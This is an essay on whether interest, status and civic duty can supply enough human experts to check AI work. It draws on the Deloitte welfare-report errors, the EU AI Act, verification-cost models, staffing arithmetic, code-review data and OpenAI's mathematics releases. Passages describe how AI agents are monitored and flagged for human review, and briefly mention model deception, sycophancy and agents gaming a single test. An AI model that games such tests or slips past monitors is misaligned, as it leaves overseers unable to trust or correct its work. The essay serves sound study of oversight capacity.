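# Can non-market motives supply enough human experts to oversee AI?

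## What the question asks and why it arises

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people evaluate, audit and correct what AI systems produce, and have the power to reject it. This requires people who know a field well enough to notice an AI system's mistakes. So far, most of them have learned their field to earn a living. If AI systems come to do most expert work, employers may stop paying for expertise. The people who oversee AI would then need another reason to acquire it, such as interest in the subject, the respect of their peers or a sense of public duty. It is an open question whether these motives can produce enough experts, or only small communities of enthusiasts.

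A case from Australia shows the kind of work that overseeing AI requires. In July 2025 a government department published a 237-page report on automated penalties in the welfare system, which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars to write. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a professor of public and constitutional law at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed outside her field. The book did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal court judge (Newsday, 2025). In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, but it did not answer when reporters asked whether AI had produced the errors. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), the firm also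 said that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. Judging that claim also requires knowledge of welfare law.

Rudge gave a civic reason for speaking up: the report had misstated the law to a government that relied on it. Neither Newsday nor Paoli mentions a fee. But a university employed him to know welfare law. If nobody had, and nobody would employ the next person like him, would anyone still have noticed the error?

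The mistakes in this case were easy to catch. An Australian senator said a first-year student would be in deep trouble for such mistakes, and anyone with a library catalogue could have looked for the missing book. It would be harder to catch a real court judgment that is cited correctly but doesn't support the sentence it is cited for, because a catalogue wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

### Who counts as an expert, and what counts as unpaid

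*Oversight*, as used here, includes the power to reject. Rudge had no such power, which is why he went to the press. An official who signs off on an AI analysis she cannot follow has the power but lacks the understanding to use it well. The European Union's AI Act requires both for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is possible only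 if such people exist.

An *expert* is a person who can find errors in a field that an educated outsider would miss. Economists usually mean something broader. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor 2024), an essay by a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines expertise as whatever knowledge or competency a task requires, from coding an app to catering a meal. The narrower sense matters because a lot of skill does not include the ability to find errors. Autor imagines replacing an old fuse box with the help of a YouTube video and discovering partway through that his fuse box differs from the one in the video. He can follow the steps, but he doesn't know what to do when they don't fit his house. A hobbyist who gets pleasing results from an AI tool may be in the same position, and counting such hobbyists as overseers would overestimate the supply.

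Amateurs can be experts too. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gives historical baseball statistics as an example of expertise that isn't a sound basis for a career. Someone who has mastered them is still an expert, able to catch a false figure that most readers would miss.

A *non-market motive* is a reason to learn or work other than pay or the prospect of later pay. It may be an *intrinsic* motive (interest in or enjoyment of the activity itself), a *status* motive (the wish for recognition by people whose judgement one values), or a *civic* motive (a sense of duty to a community or the public). A programmer might fix a bug because the puzzle is fun, because people she admires will see the fix, or because hospitals run the software. Often her motive will be a mixture of these.

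Plenty of unpaid work has a market motive. A graduate who works for free in the hope of getting a job is motivated by future pay. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an extreme case, in which novices compete so hard to train under the best experts that the wage for those places falls to zero, and all of them are there for their future earnings. Work done without a fee may also be covered by a salary. A professor who reviews a paper gets nothing from the journal, but her university pays her for that time. Rudge's case looks at least partly like hers. A rough test is whether the person would still do the work, and would still have learned how, without the salary and career behind it.

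### Why pay could fall while the need remains

Autor argues that expertise commands a premium when it is necessary for some objective and relatively few people have it. He compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who both make rapid decisions to prevent collisions. In 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards tomorrow, but a guard would need years of education and apprenticeship to become a controller. The National Academies add that somebody must also want to buy what the expertise produces. Few people today can do slide-rule mathematics, for example, but the skill can't support a career because there is no demand for it.

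AI can lower wages by making a skill abundant. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, and navigation apps have put much the same knowledge on every phone. The National Academies report that there are about as many London cabbies as ever, but that their earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber arrived. Passengers can see for themselves whether they have reached the right address, but a minister who commissions an analysis of welfare law needs an expert to tell her whether it gets the law right.

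Markets may pay for less expert checking of AI than society needs. Experts have mostly been paid to produce things such as briefs, diagnoses and code, and they learned to recognise bad work by doing that job. If a machine can write a brief for almost nothing, only the checking is left to pay for, and a buyer will pay no more for it than the errors would cost that buyer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which machines do most of the work and people struggle to verify it. A firm that uses unchecked AI work keeps the savings while others bear part of the damage from hidden errors, so it can be rational for the firm to skip checks that society needs.

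There are already hints of this. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its contract, though the senator wanted the whole fee back. In June 2025, Paoli notes, the British accounting regulator warned that the four largest accounting firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits. When economists call expertise necessary, they mean that someone who will pay for it needs it. The public could need expert checking even if no one would pay for it.

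Autor himself is more hopeful. He thinks AI could let more people do expert work, and that tools usually make expertise more valuable. A nail gun, for example, saves a roofer time and is a hazard to a home hobbyist. But he presents this hopeful outcome as attainable, not as a forecast, and he says the real risk AI poses to labour markets is that it could devalue expertise.

Both outcomes have happened before. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied how automation changed some 300 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. For accounting clerks, this was the easier part of the job, and they kept the problem-solving. Their real wages rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job and kept the counting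 and stocking. Their wages fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

So AI could raise or lower expert pay, depending on which part of the job it automates. If it produces the work and leaves people to judge it, their pay may rise as the accounting clerks' did. But neither clerk example suggests that the number of experts would grow. Accounting clerks became fewer as their pay rose, and inventory clerks became more numerous as their job came to require less expertise. The data also end in 2018, before generative AI.

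### Where senior people come from

Experts need somewhere to practise as well as a reason to. A junior accountant who reconciles bank statements earns the firm a little money while learning what normal books look like and how they go wrong. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this arrangement the "Missing Junior Loop". They treat accumulated practice as a stock that shrinks unless people keep renewing it. A junior who works beside a senior sees which few facts the senior attends to and how many she ignores. Without that exposure, the junior can't later tell when an AI system has relied on the wrong ones. Once the system does the routine work for less than a junior's wage, a firm has a strong reason to hand the work over. The firm saves money immediately, but the resulting lack of a senior becomes noticeable only many years later, quite possibly at a different firm.

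The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) reported a concern that automated industrial plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run the machinery by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that people who learn it in a classroom without practice will probably not understand or remember much of it. It also fades without use, so experienced operators who only monitor the machinery may become inexperienced.

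In Ide's model, juniors can't buy the practice because they start with no wealth and can't borrow against a skill, which no lender can repossess. They work in exchange for training instead, and automating entry-level tasks makes that work less valuable. Learning can suffer even if the number of junior jobs holds steady, since some novices end up with worse mentors. However, AI that saves experts' supervision time might let each of them take on more novices, and then the best practices would spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like displacement, but he concedes that it does not yet show where the affected juniors go.

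Juniors who keep their jobs may still lose the practice that builds expertise. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a February 2026 reply to Autor by researchers at Queen's University in Ontario, argues in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the beginners whose output gains most from AI may be the least likely to become experts, because the tool does the difficult work for them. Promotion often depends on early output, so a junior who takes the time to struggle through that work falls behind colleagues who don't. The reply argues from incentives and doesn't measure how many juniors behave this way.

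Getting hours from existing experts is different from producing new ones. A retired auditor who spends her Saturdays checking AI-written accounts supplies hours. A twenty-year-old who sets out to become as good as she is must give up years, with no prospect of a salary. A sense of duty might well be strong enough to motivate the auditor but much too weak to motivate the twenty-year-old. The auditor also built her skill during a paid career, so her volunteering is little evidence about whether anyone would build that skill without one. A country could have plenty of volunteer overseers for two decades and then run short as they died or their skills declined.

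### The pessimistic argument

Put together, the worry runs like this:

1. Overseeing AI work takes many experts.
2. Becoming an expert takes years of practice.
3. The labour market will no longer pay people enough to support those years.
4. Interest, status and civic duty will carry only a few people through them.
5. So the supply of experts will fall short of what oversight requires.

The best reply to the concern about too few experts is that a small group with good AI tools could check the AI work where errors matter most.

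The strongest reply to the claim that experts need years of practice is that AI can simulate the practice. Catalini and colleagues expect personalised simulations to be far more efficient than traditional education and on-the-job training. Bainbridge saw a limit to this forty years earlier. A simulator can teach general strategies for unfamiliar trouble, but it can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Autor also cites a study in which customer-service agents with an AI tool reached the level of experienced colleagues in three months instead of ten. Their output improved while they were using the tool, but this doesn't show whether they could catch its mistakes.

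The reply about pay is that human checking will be paid more as it becomes the scarce input. History gives this some support. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new kinds of work have repeatedly created new kinds of expertise that command a premium.

People who no longer had to sell their expertise for a living might have far more time to pursue it for its own sake. If so, today's volunteer numbers understate how many experts might volunteer.

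The conclusion also doesn't follow if governments pay for experts whom the market won't pay for. The premises leave out tax-funded pay, which is neither a market wage nor a non-market motive.

The premise about pay seems the weakest, partly because it is in tension with the premise about numbers. If many experts are necessary, and the people who need them know it and are themselves harmed by errors, then by Autor's reasoning the experts' wages should not fall. The pessimist's argument requires that errors either harm people who aren't buying the checks or stay hidden until long after the sale. Catalini and colleagues give reasons to expect both. The Deloitte report fits this pattern, since a reader who was not the customer exposed its errors, but one case can't show how common the pattern is.

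## How much expert checking AI work needs

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that overseeing AI takes many experts. The number needed depends on what they are supposed to achieve, and people who say there are "enough" overseers can mean different things.

Having "enough" experts may mean coverage, breadth or independence. Coverage means that experts check a set share of AI output, such as one legal brief in twenty. Breadth means that every field where AI errors could do serious harm has people who can find them. Independence means that experts are too numerous and scattered for any single employer or political faction to control them all.

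A country can have one of these without the others. If it has 1,000 welfare lawyers and nobody who understands dams, the lawyers could check many AI-written analyses of welfare law, but nobody would be able to catch a mistake in the design of a spillway. If it also has plenty of dam engineers, but all the lawyers and engineers work for the company that sells the AI, coverage and breadth look fine, but errors could go unreported if the company doesn't want to hear about them.

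Reviewers' independence matters even when they are all honest. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. If they had the same teacher and rely on the same shortcuts, they may overlook the same errors, in which case the second review adds little.

Unpaid experts could help most with independence, since no employer can threaten to stop their pay. It is less clear that they could cover a wide range of fields, because nobody can assign a volunteer to a field she finds dull.

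### When a firm will pay for a check

Catalini and colleagues give a formula for what a check costs:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out how good a piece of work is. A programmer finds out in milliseconds whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience reduces the need to wait, because someone who has seen many similar cases can often predict how a new one will turn out.

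The delay before the outcome is known can matter more than any other term in the formula. Suppose a court will rule on a legal brief in three months, but a pension fund won't know for 20 years whether its investment strategy worked. At the same wage and level of experience, the strategy costs 80 times as much to verify as the brief.

Catalini and colleagues treat verification partly as insurance. Reading the strategy might take an expert only an afternoon, but if she approves it, she is answerable for it until the result is known. The fund has to pay her for bearing that risk as well as for her time.

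In the model, a firm pays for a check only if the cost is below its verification budget, the most it would spend to make sure the work is sound. Catalini and colleagues use the term "verifiable share" for the tasks that are cheap enough to both automate and verify. As long as only firms pay for checks, the *verified share*, the fraction of AI work that competent people actually check, can't exceed the verifiable share. It can be lower, because firms can skip checks they could afford.

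A firm can multiply its AI output by buying more computing power, but it can't multiply its experts' hours in the same way, so at some point it has to ration their time by checking samples and concentrating on the riskiest work. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to go where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Where the harm is spread thinly over many people, or the law is weakly enforced, they expect spending on expert oversight to collapse and firms to deploy AI without it.

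More experience doesn't always make checking cheaper, because experienced people charge more. If an expert with twice the experience earns twice the wage, the two changes cancel out. Catalini and colleagues also consider a variant in which wages rise faster than experience:

wage = base rate × experience^ζ, with ζ greater than 1

If ζ is 1.5, for instance, doubling an expert's experience multiplies her wage by about 2.8. She works faster, but each check still costs about 1.4 times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease". The best experts would be too expensive for ordinary checking, even though they'd be the most likely to notice something wrong.

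This variant doesn't fit easily with the pessimistic argument that mastery will stop paying. If expert checkers earn more and more, people have a good reason to train as experts, and the shortage is of affordable checks. If expert wages collapse instead, the formula implies that checking gets cheaper at first. Then fewer people learn the field, experience shrinks and the cost climbs again. In that case, volunteers would be most useful after checking began to look cheap, which is also when a shortage of new experts would be easiest to overlook.

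The formula fits some kinds of checking better than others. Chris Rudge, the Sydney academic who exposed the errors in Deloitte's welfare report, could establish that a book did not exist without waiting years. Catalini and colleagues accept that checking an answer is sometimes far easier than understanding how it came about, and they give mathematical proofs as an example. For errors of this kind, the hours a competent person needs are a better guide to the cost of checking than the feedback delay. Hours are a poor guide for a pension strategy, because reading it can't settle whether it will work. Volunteers can supply hours, but it's hard to see how they could supply the insurance, since an unpaid reviewer can't compensate the pensioners if she turns out to be wrong.

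### Scrutiny from the public

Firms are not the only possible checkers. Catalini and colleagues add the public in a second formula:

total experience = experience inside the firm + openness × experience among the public

Openness runs from 0, where outsiders can see nothing, to 1. A company makes a model more open by publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders can then probe the model for failures and test the company's safety claims. If a firm has 100 units of experience and the public has 1,000, raising openness from 0 to 0.1 doubles the total from 100 to 200. Full openness raises it to 1,100.

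Catalini and colleagues also argue for openness on the grounds that people who use an open model in many industries and languages run into failures that its developer would never have seen. They concede that openness also helps people who want to do harm. They say that whether the benefit outweighs this is an empirical question, but they think the evidence favours openness.

The formula leaves out why anyone would do the scrutinising. Catalini and colleagues mention researchers who attack models to find their weaknesses and others who study how models work inside, but don't say what motivates them. Many researchers are paid by a university or a company, so some of this "public" experience probably depends on pay.

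The openness formula also omits the hours people spend checking. Elsewhere in the same model, Catalini and colleagues calculate the human capacity for oversight by multiplying experience by the time people spend on it. The openness formula counts a thousand brilliant outsiders in full even if they spend no time on an AI model and so add nothing to that capacity. Publishing an AI model's weights lets people check it, but someone still has to want to spend the time.

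Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do too little checking because each firm pays for all of its own checking while most of the benefit goes to others. Volunteers are in an even worse position, since they give up their free time and get almost none of the benefit. If everyone reasoned like the firms in the model, the public would do hardly any checking. The openness formula works only if members of the public have reasons to check that firms lack, such as curiosity, the respect of other researchers or a sense of duty. The model therefore depends on non-market motives, but it doesn't estimate how strong they are.

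### A staffing example

Some invented numbers illustrate how many experts might be needed. Suppose the AI systems in a country's public services produce 1 million consequential pieces of work a week, such as benefit decisions and engineering reports. If experts check 5 percent of them and each check takes 30 minutes, they will do 50,000 checks a week, which will take 25,000 hours.

The country needs 1,000 experts if each spends 25 hours a week on checking and the rest of her time keeping up with her field, or 10,000 if it relies on volunteers who each give two and a half hours a week. The table changes one assumption at a time.

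| Assumption | Hours a week | People at 25 hours each | Volunteers at 2.5 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI produces 10 million outputs | 250,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Experts check 1 percent | 5,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Experts check everything | 500,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| A check takes 5 minutes | 4,167 | 167 | 1,667 |
| A check takes 4 hours | 200,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
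| Two experts check each sampled output | 50,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Changing several assumptions at once widens the range. With a 1 percent sample and five-minute checks, 33 people or 333 volunteers would be enough. With 10 million outputs, a 5 percent sample and four-hour checks, the country would need 80,000 people or 800,000 volunteers. A club could supply 333 volunteers, but I doubt one could supply 800,000.

 

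The number of checkers needed also depends on how many hours each person gives. If volunteers gave one hour a week instead of two and a half, the country would need 25,000 of them instead of 10,000. Every checker also spends some time on other tasks, such as reading about changes in the rules. If this takes half an hour a week, a volunteer who gives two and a half hours has two left for checking, and the country needs 12,500 volunteers. For people who give 25 hours a week, the same half hour raises the number needed only from 1,000 to about 1,020.

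Turnover makes the difference much larger. If the 1,000 regular checkers stay for 20 years on average and the 10,000 volunteers stay for four, the country must find 50 new experts a year to replace the regular checkers and 2,500 to replace the volunteers. Each new expert must first spend years learning a field. These tenures are guesses, but whatever the real figures are, splitting the work into small donations of time makes each donation easier to give while multiplying the number of people who must become experts.

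A random check of 5 percent of outputs is more likely to include a repeated error than a single one. If the AI gets one patient's dose wrong, there is a 95 percent chance that nobody checks that output. If it makes the same mistake 59 times in a week, there is a 95 percent chance that the sample includes at least one instance, and an expert may then recognise the mistake and trace the rest.

Experts can estimate how often AI goes wrong by checking a random sample of its output, and the sample size they need hardly depends on how much the AI produces. If an error affects one output in 1,000, experts who reliably recognise it need to check about 3,000 outputs to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one example, whether the AI produced 1 million outputs that week or 100 million. At 30 minutes per output, checking 3,000 in a week takes 60 people working 25 hours each.

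But those 60 people cover only one field. Knowing how often AI gets tax advice wrong doesn't help anyone estimate how often it misreads X-rays. Twenty fields would take 1,200 people, which is more than the original example required. And if the error affects one output in a million, experts would have to check about 3 million outputs to have the same chance of seeing it.

The number of experts that oversight needs depends heavily on its purpose. A few dozen people in each field could keep track of common errors, however much AI produces. Stopping individual errors before they hurt someone takes more people as output grows, unless the experts can tell in advance which outputs are risky.

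### What has happened to human review so far

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on what happens when AI produces more work than the available experts can check, because they record who reviewed what. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year.

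The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

He and colleagues also found that the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share with silent approvals, in which a person let the change through without commenting, stayed at about half. A silent approval may follow an hour of careful reading or a quick glance, and the records don't show which.

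Despite these percentages, the amount of checking increased because there were so many more pull requests. A rough calculation from the figures suggests that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so most of the extra commenting seems to have come from additional reviewers. If that holds elsewhere, asking existing experts to check more would mostly produce more approvals without comments, and more careful checking would require more people.

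It isn't clear that this hurt the company. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and engineers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. Someone who thinks a few human checkers are enough could reasonably cite these results. The researchers read them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

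The pattern in publicly visible code is similar but weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady after AI coding agents arrived. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. "Fleet operators" had the lowest review rate of any group, and their rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

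Inside the AI companies, each piece of AI work already gets far less human attention. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human.

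At 30 minutes each, reading 50 transcripts takes 25 hours, which is one person's work in the staffing example. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 2,000 people. Reading the 50 transcripts is only part of Anthropic's human oversight, since employees also supervise the agents they direct. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how many problems people missed by leaving the other transcripts to machines. That depends on how good the automated review is, and Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

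The imbalance could become much greater. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one of three futures that Anthropic presents as possible, in which companies of 100 people do the work of organisations of 100,000. Even if all 100 people spent all their time checking, they would have less than four seconds for each hour of work that an employee of the larger organisation would have done.

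None of this shows how many overseers a whole economy would need. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing data consist mainly of tests of what AI can do, and may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace with it. The paper proposes measures that would track this. Until someone collects such figures across many fields, an estimate of the total would depend mostly on its assumptions, as the staffing example does.

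### Checking that the law requires

Laws can lead firms to use more experts than they otherwise would. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, how much a firm checks depends on how much of the damage from its errors it has to bear. Suppose another hour of expert checking costs a firm $100 and prevents $1,000 of expected harm. If the firm bears 5 percent of the harm, checking saves it only $50, so it skips the hour. If a change in liability law makes it bear 20 percent, checking saves it $200, so it pays for the hour.

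The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems. But it sets no general ratio of overseers to outputs, so one person might oversee a system that makes a hundred decisions a week or one that makes a hundred thousand. The number of jobs the Act creates therefore depends on how organisations and regulators interpret it.

The Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches, so the demand for checkers grows with use. If a system produced 10,000 such matches a week and each person took five minutes per match, checking them would take about 1,670 hours a week, or 67 people working 25 hours each. Confirming a match takes less training than judging an analysis of welfare law, so these would be some of the easier posts to fill.

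An organisation that must by law have an overseer will usually have to hire one, so legal demand is mostly paid demand. This weakens the pessimist's premise about pay in the fields the law covers. But legal demand could also make experts less independent. Catalini and colleagues expect that when firms have to answer for AI errors, the best experts will cluster in a few large companies with enough capital to cover the losses. Coverage would improve, but the experts would depend on those companies for work.

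If there are too few experts, a legal duty also can't supply them, and an organisation that can't find a competent overseer may appoint someone who signs whatever the system produces. This would be hard to detect from records alone. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, an approval without comments looks the same in the records whether or not the reviewer understood the change.

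## Whether a small group with AI tools would be enough

In the staffing example, cutting each check from 30 minutes to five reduced the number of full-time checkers from 1,000 to 167. AI tools might make reductions like this routine. If one expert with good tools could check as much as a hundred experts do now, it wouldn't matter much that interest, status and civic duty draw only a few people into each field.

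### How tools could multiply what an expert checks

Checking an answer is often less work than finding it. A computer may need years to find the two large primes that multiply to a given number, but anyone with the primes can multiply them in seconds. For research problems the gap is usually smaller. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to company figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, developing the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. The 17 hours don't include the time mathematicians have since spent trying to follow the argument.

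AI tools can also look for errors and leave a person to judge what they find. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading journal, which researchers translated into a formal language by hand and reviewed. Several AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations that the human reviewers had missed. In seven other cases, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. People judged every finding before changing anything.

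How much time an AI tool saves an expert depends on how much work it leaves her. Suppose she spends an hour on each check, 50 minutes looking for possible errors and ten deciding whether they matter. A tool that did all the looking would let her do six checks an hour, but no more than that unless it also took over some of the deciding. If it produced 20 false alarms per check and each took three minutes to dismiss, she would be slower than she was without it.

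### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

The case for a small group is strongest in mathematics, because a machine can check an entire proof. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A longer proof takes the kernel more time to check, but it needn't take a human more time, and nobody has to trust the proof's author.

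A person still has to check that the formal theorem is the one she cares about. Suppose she wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is an unsolved problem. If the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number, the theorem becomes trivial, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't establish the original claim about primes. She also has to check that nobody has added an axiom that assumes what the proof is supposed to establish.

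Formal statements often contain mistakes, even when written by specialists. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for such mistakes by October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Still, reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof.

A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, so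 the check didn't reveal the error in the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof too. In one place, the paper's bound requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result requires five, so the Lean version proves less than the paper claims. They don't say that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader who has checked the theorem's statement in Lean can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but she needs an expert to read any step in the paper that she wants to build on.

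### What 722 manuscripts left for human readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of an unreleased model on roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

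Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. Two months earlier OpenAI had released only ten results, all with formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped formalise those proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. The share of results with machine-checked proofs fell by more than half as the output grew from ten to hundreds. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs, so formalisation may catch up, but until then readers have to check the remaining results themselves.

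OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Accounts differ on who caught the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae cites a *Scientific American* report that experts detected it.

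Human readers also had to judge which results were important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his specialty. He told *New Scientist* that he found seven of them notable and that only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Lean can't judge importance because it only checks whether proofs are correct. Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University looked for reusable ideas instead. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) covers 38 of the 372 families and doesn't certify the proofs behind them.

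In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic recounts that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The same academic asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got a reply describing at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". An expert could investigate that claim, but anyone else would have no way to choose between the two contradictory AI outputs.

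An optimist would reply that the release has held up rather well. thezvi argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would have found many more mistakes by now if the model were bad at verifying its own work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

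But a low count of known errors is only reassuring if competent people have read most of the manuscripts closely, and readers have struggled even to get through the list of abstracts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a closer check of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. These preprints may overlap with the October release. OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, which fits Sutherland's guess.

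Random sampling would give a better estimate of how many manuscripts are flawed than waiting for critics to come forward. If 5 percent of the manuscripts without Lean proofs contain a serious error, a random 60 of them have roughly a 95 percent chance of including at least one. One person can already do part of this work. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports compiling a random 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's Lean library on a laptop, to compare their style with that of human proofs. But reading 60 unformalised papers would require experts from many fields, because the topics would range from number theory to quantum computing. The estimate also wouldn't show whether a particular manuscript is correct, so a mathematician who wants to build on one would still need someone to check it.

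### Research without a theorem to check

Most expert work has no formal statement for a machine to check it against, but people can sometimes write a test in advance that does a similar job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (abandoning a true answer to agree with the user). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score on several public tests and tried again.

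For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the behaviours. In each case, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests and refine the methods that AI finds.

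The agents greatly multiplied human effort. They produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could have inspected by rerunning them. The human skill went into the tests, which required knowing what sycophancy looks like and how a model might score well while remaining sycophantic. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A small group could do this work for behaviours that people already recognise, though it would have to renew the tests as models improved. It couldn't write a test for a failure that nobody has noticed yet, and without a test the agents have nothing to optimise for.

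In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on work that nobody could score in advance. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the agents' results as if reviewing for a major conference, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

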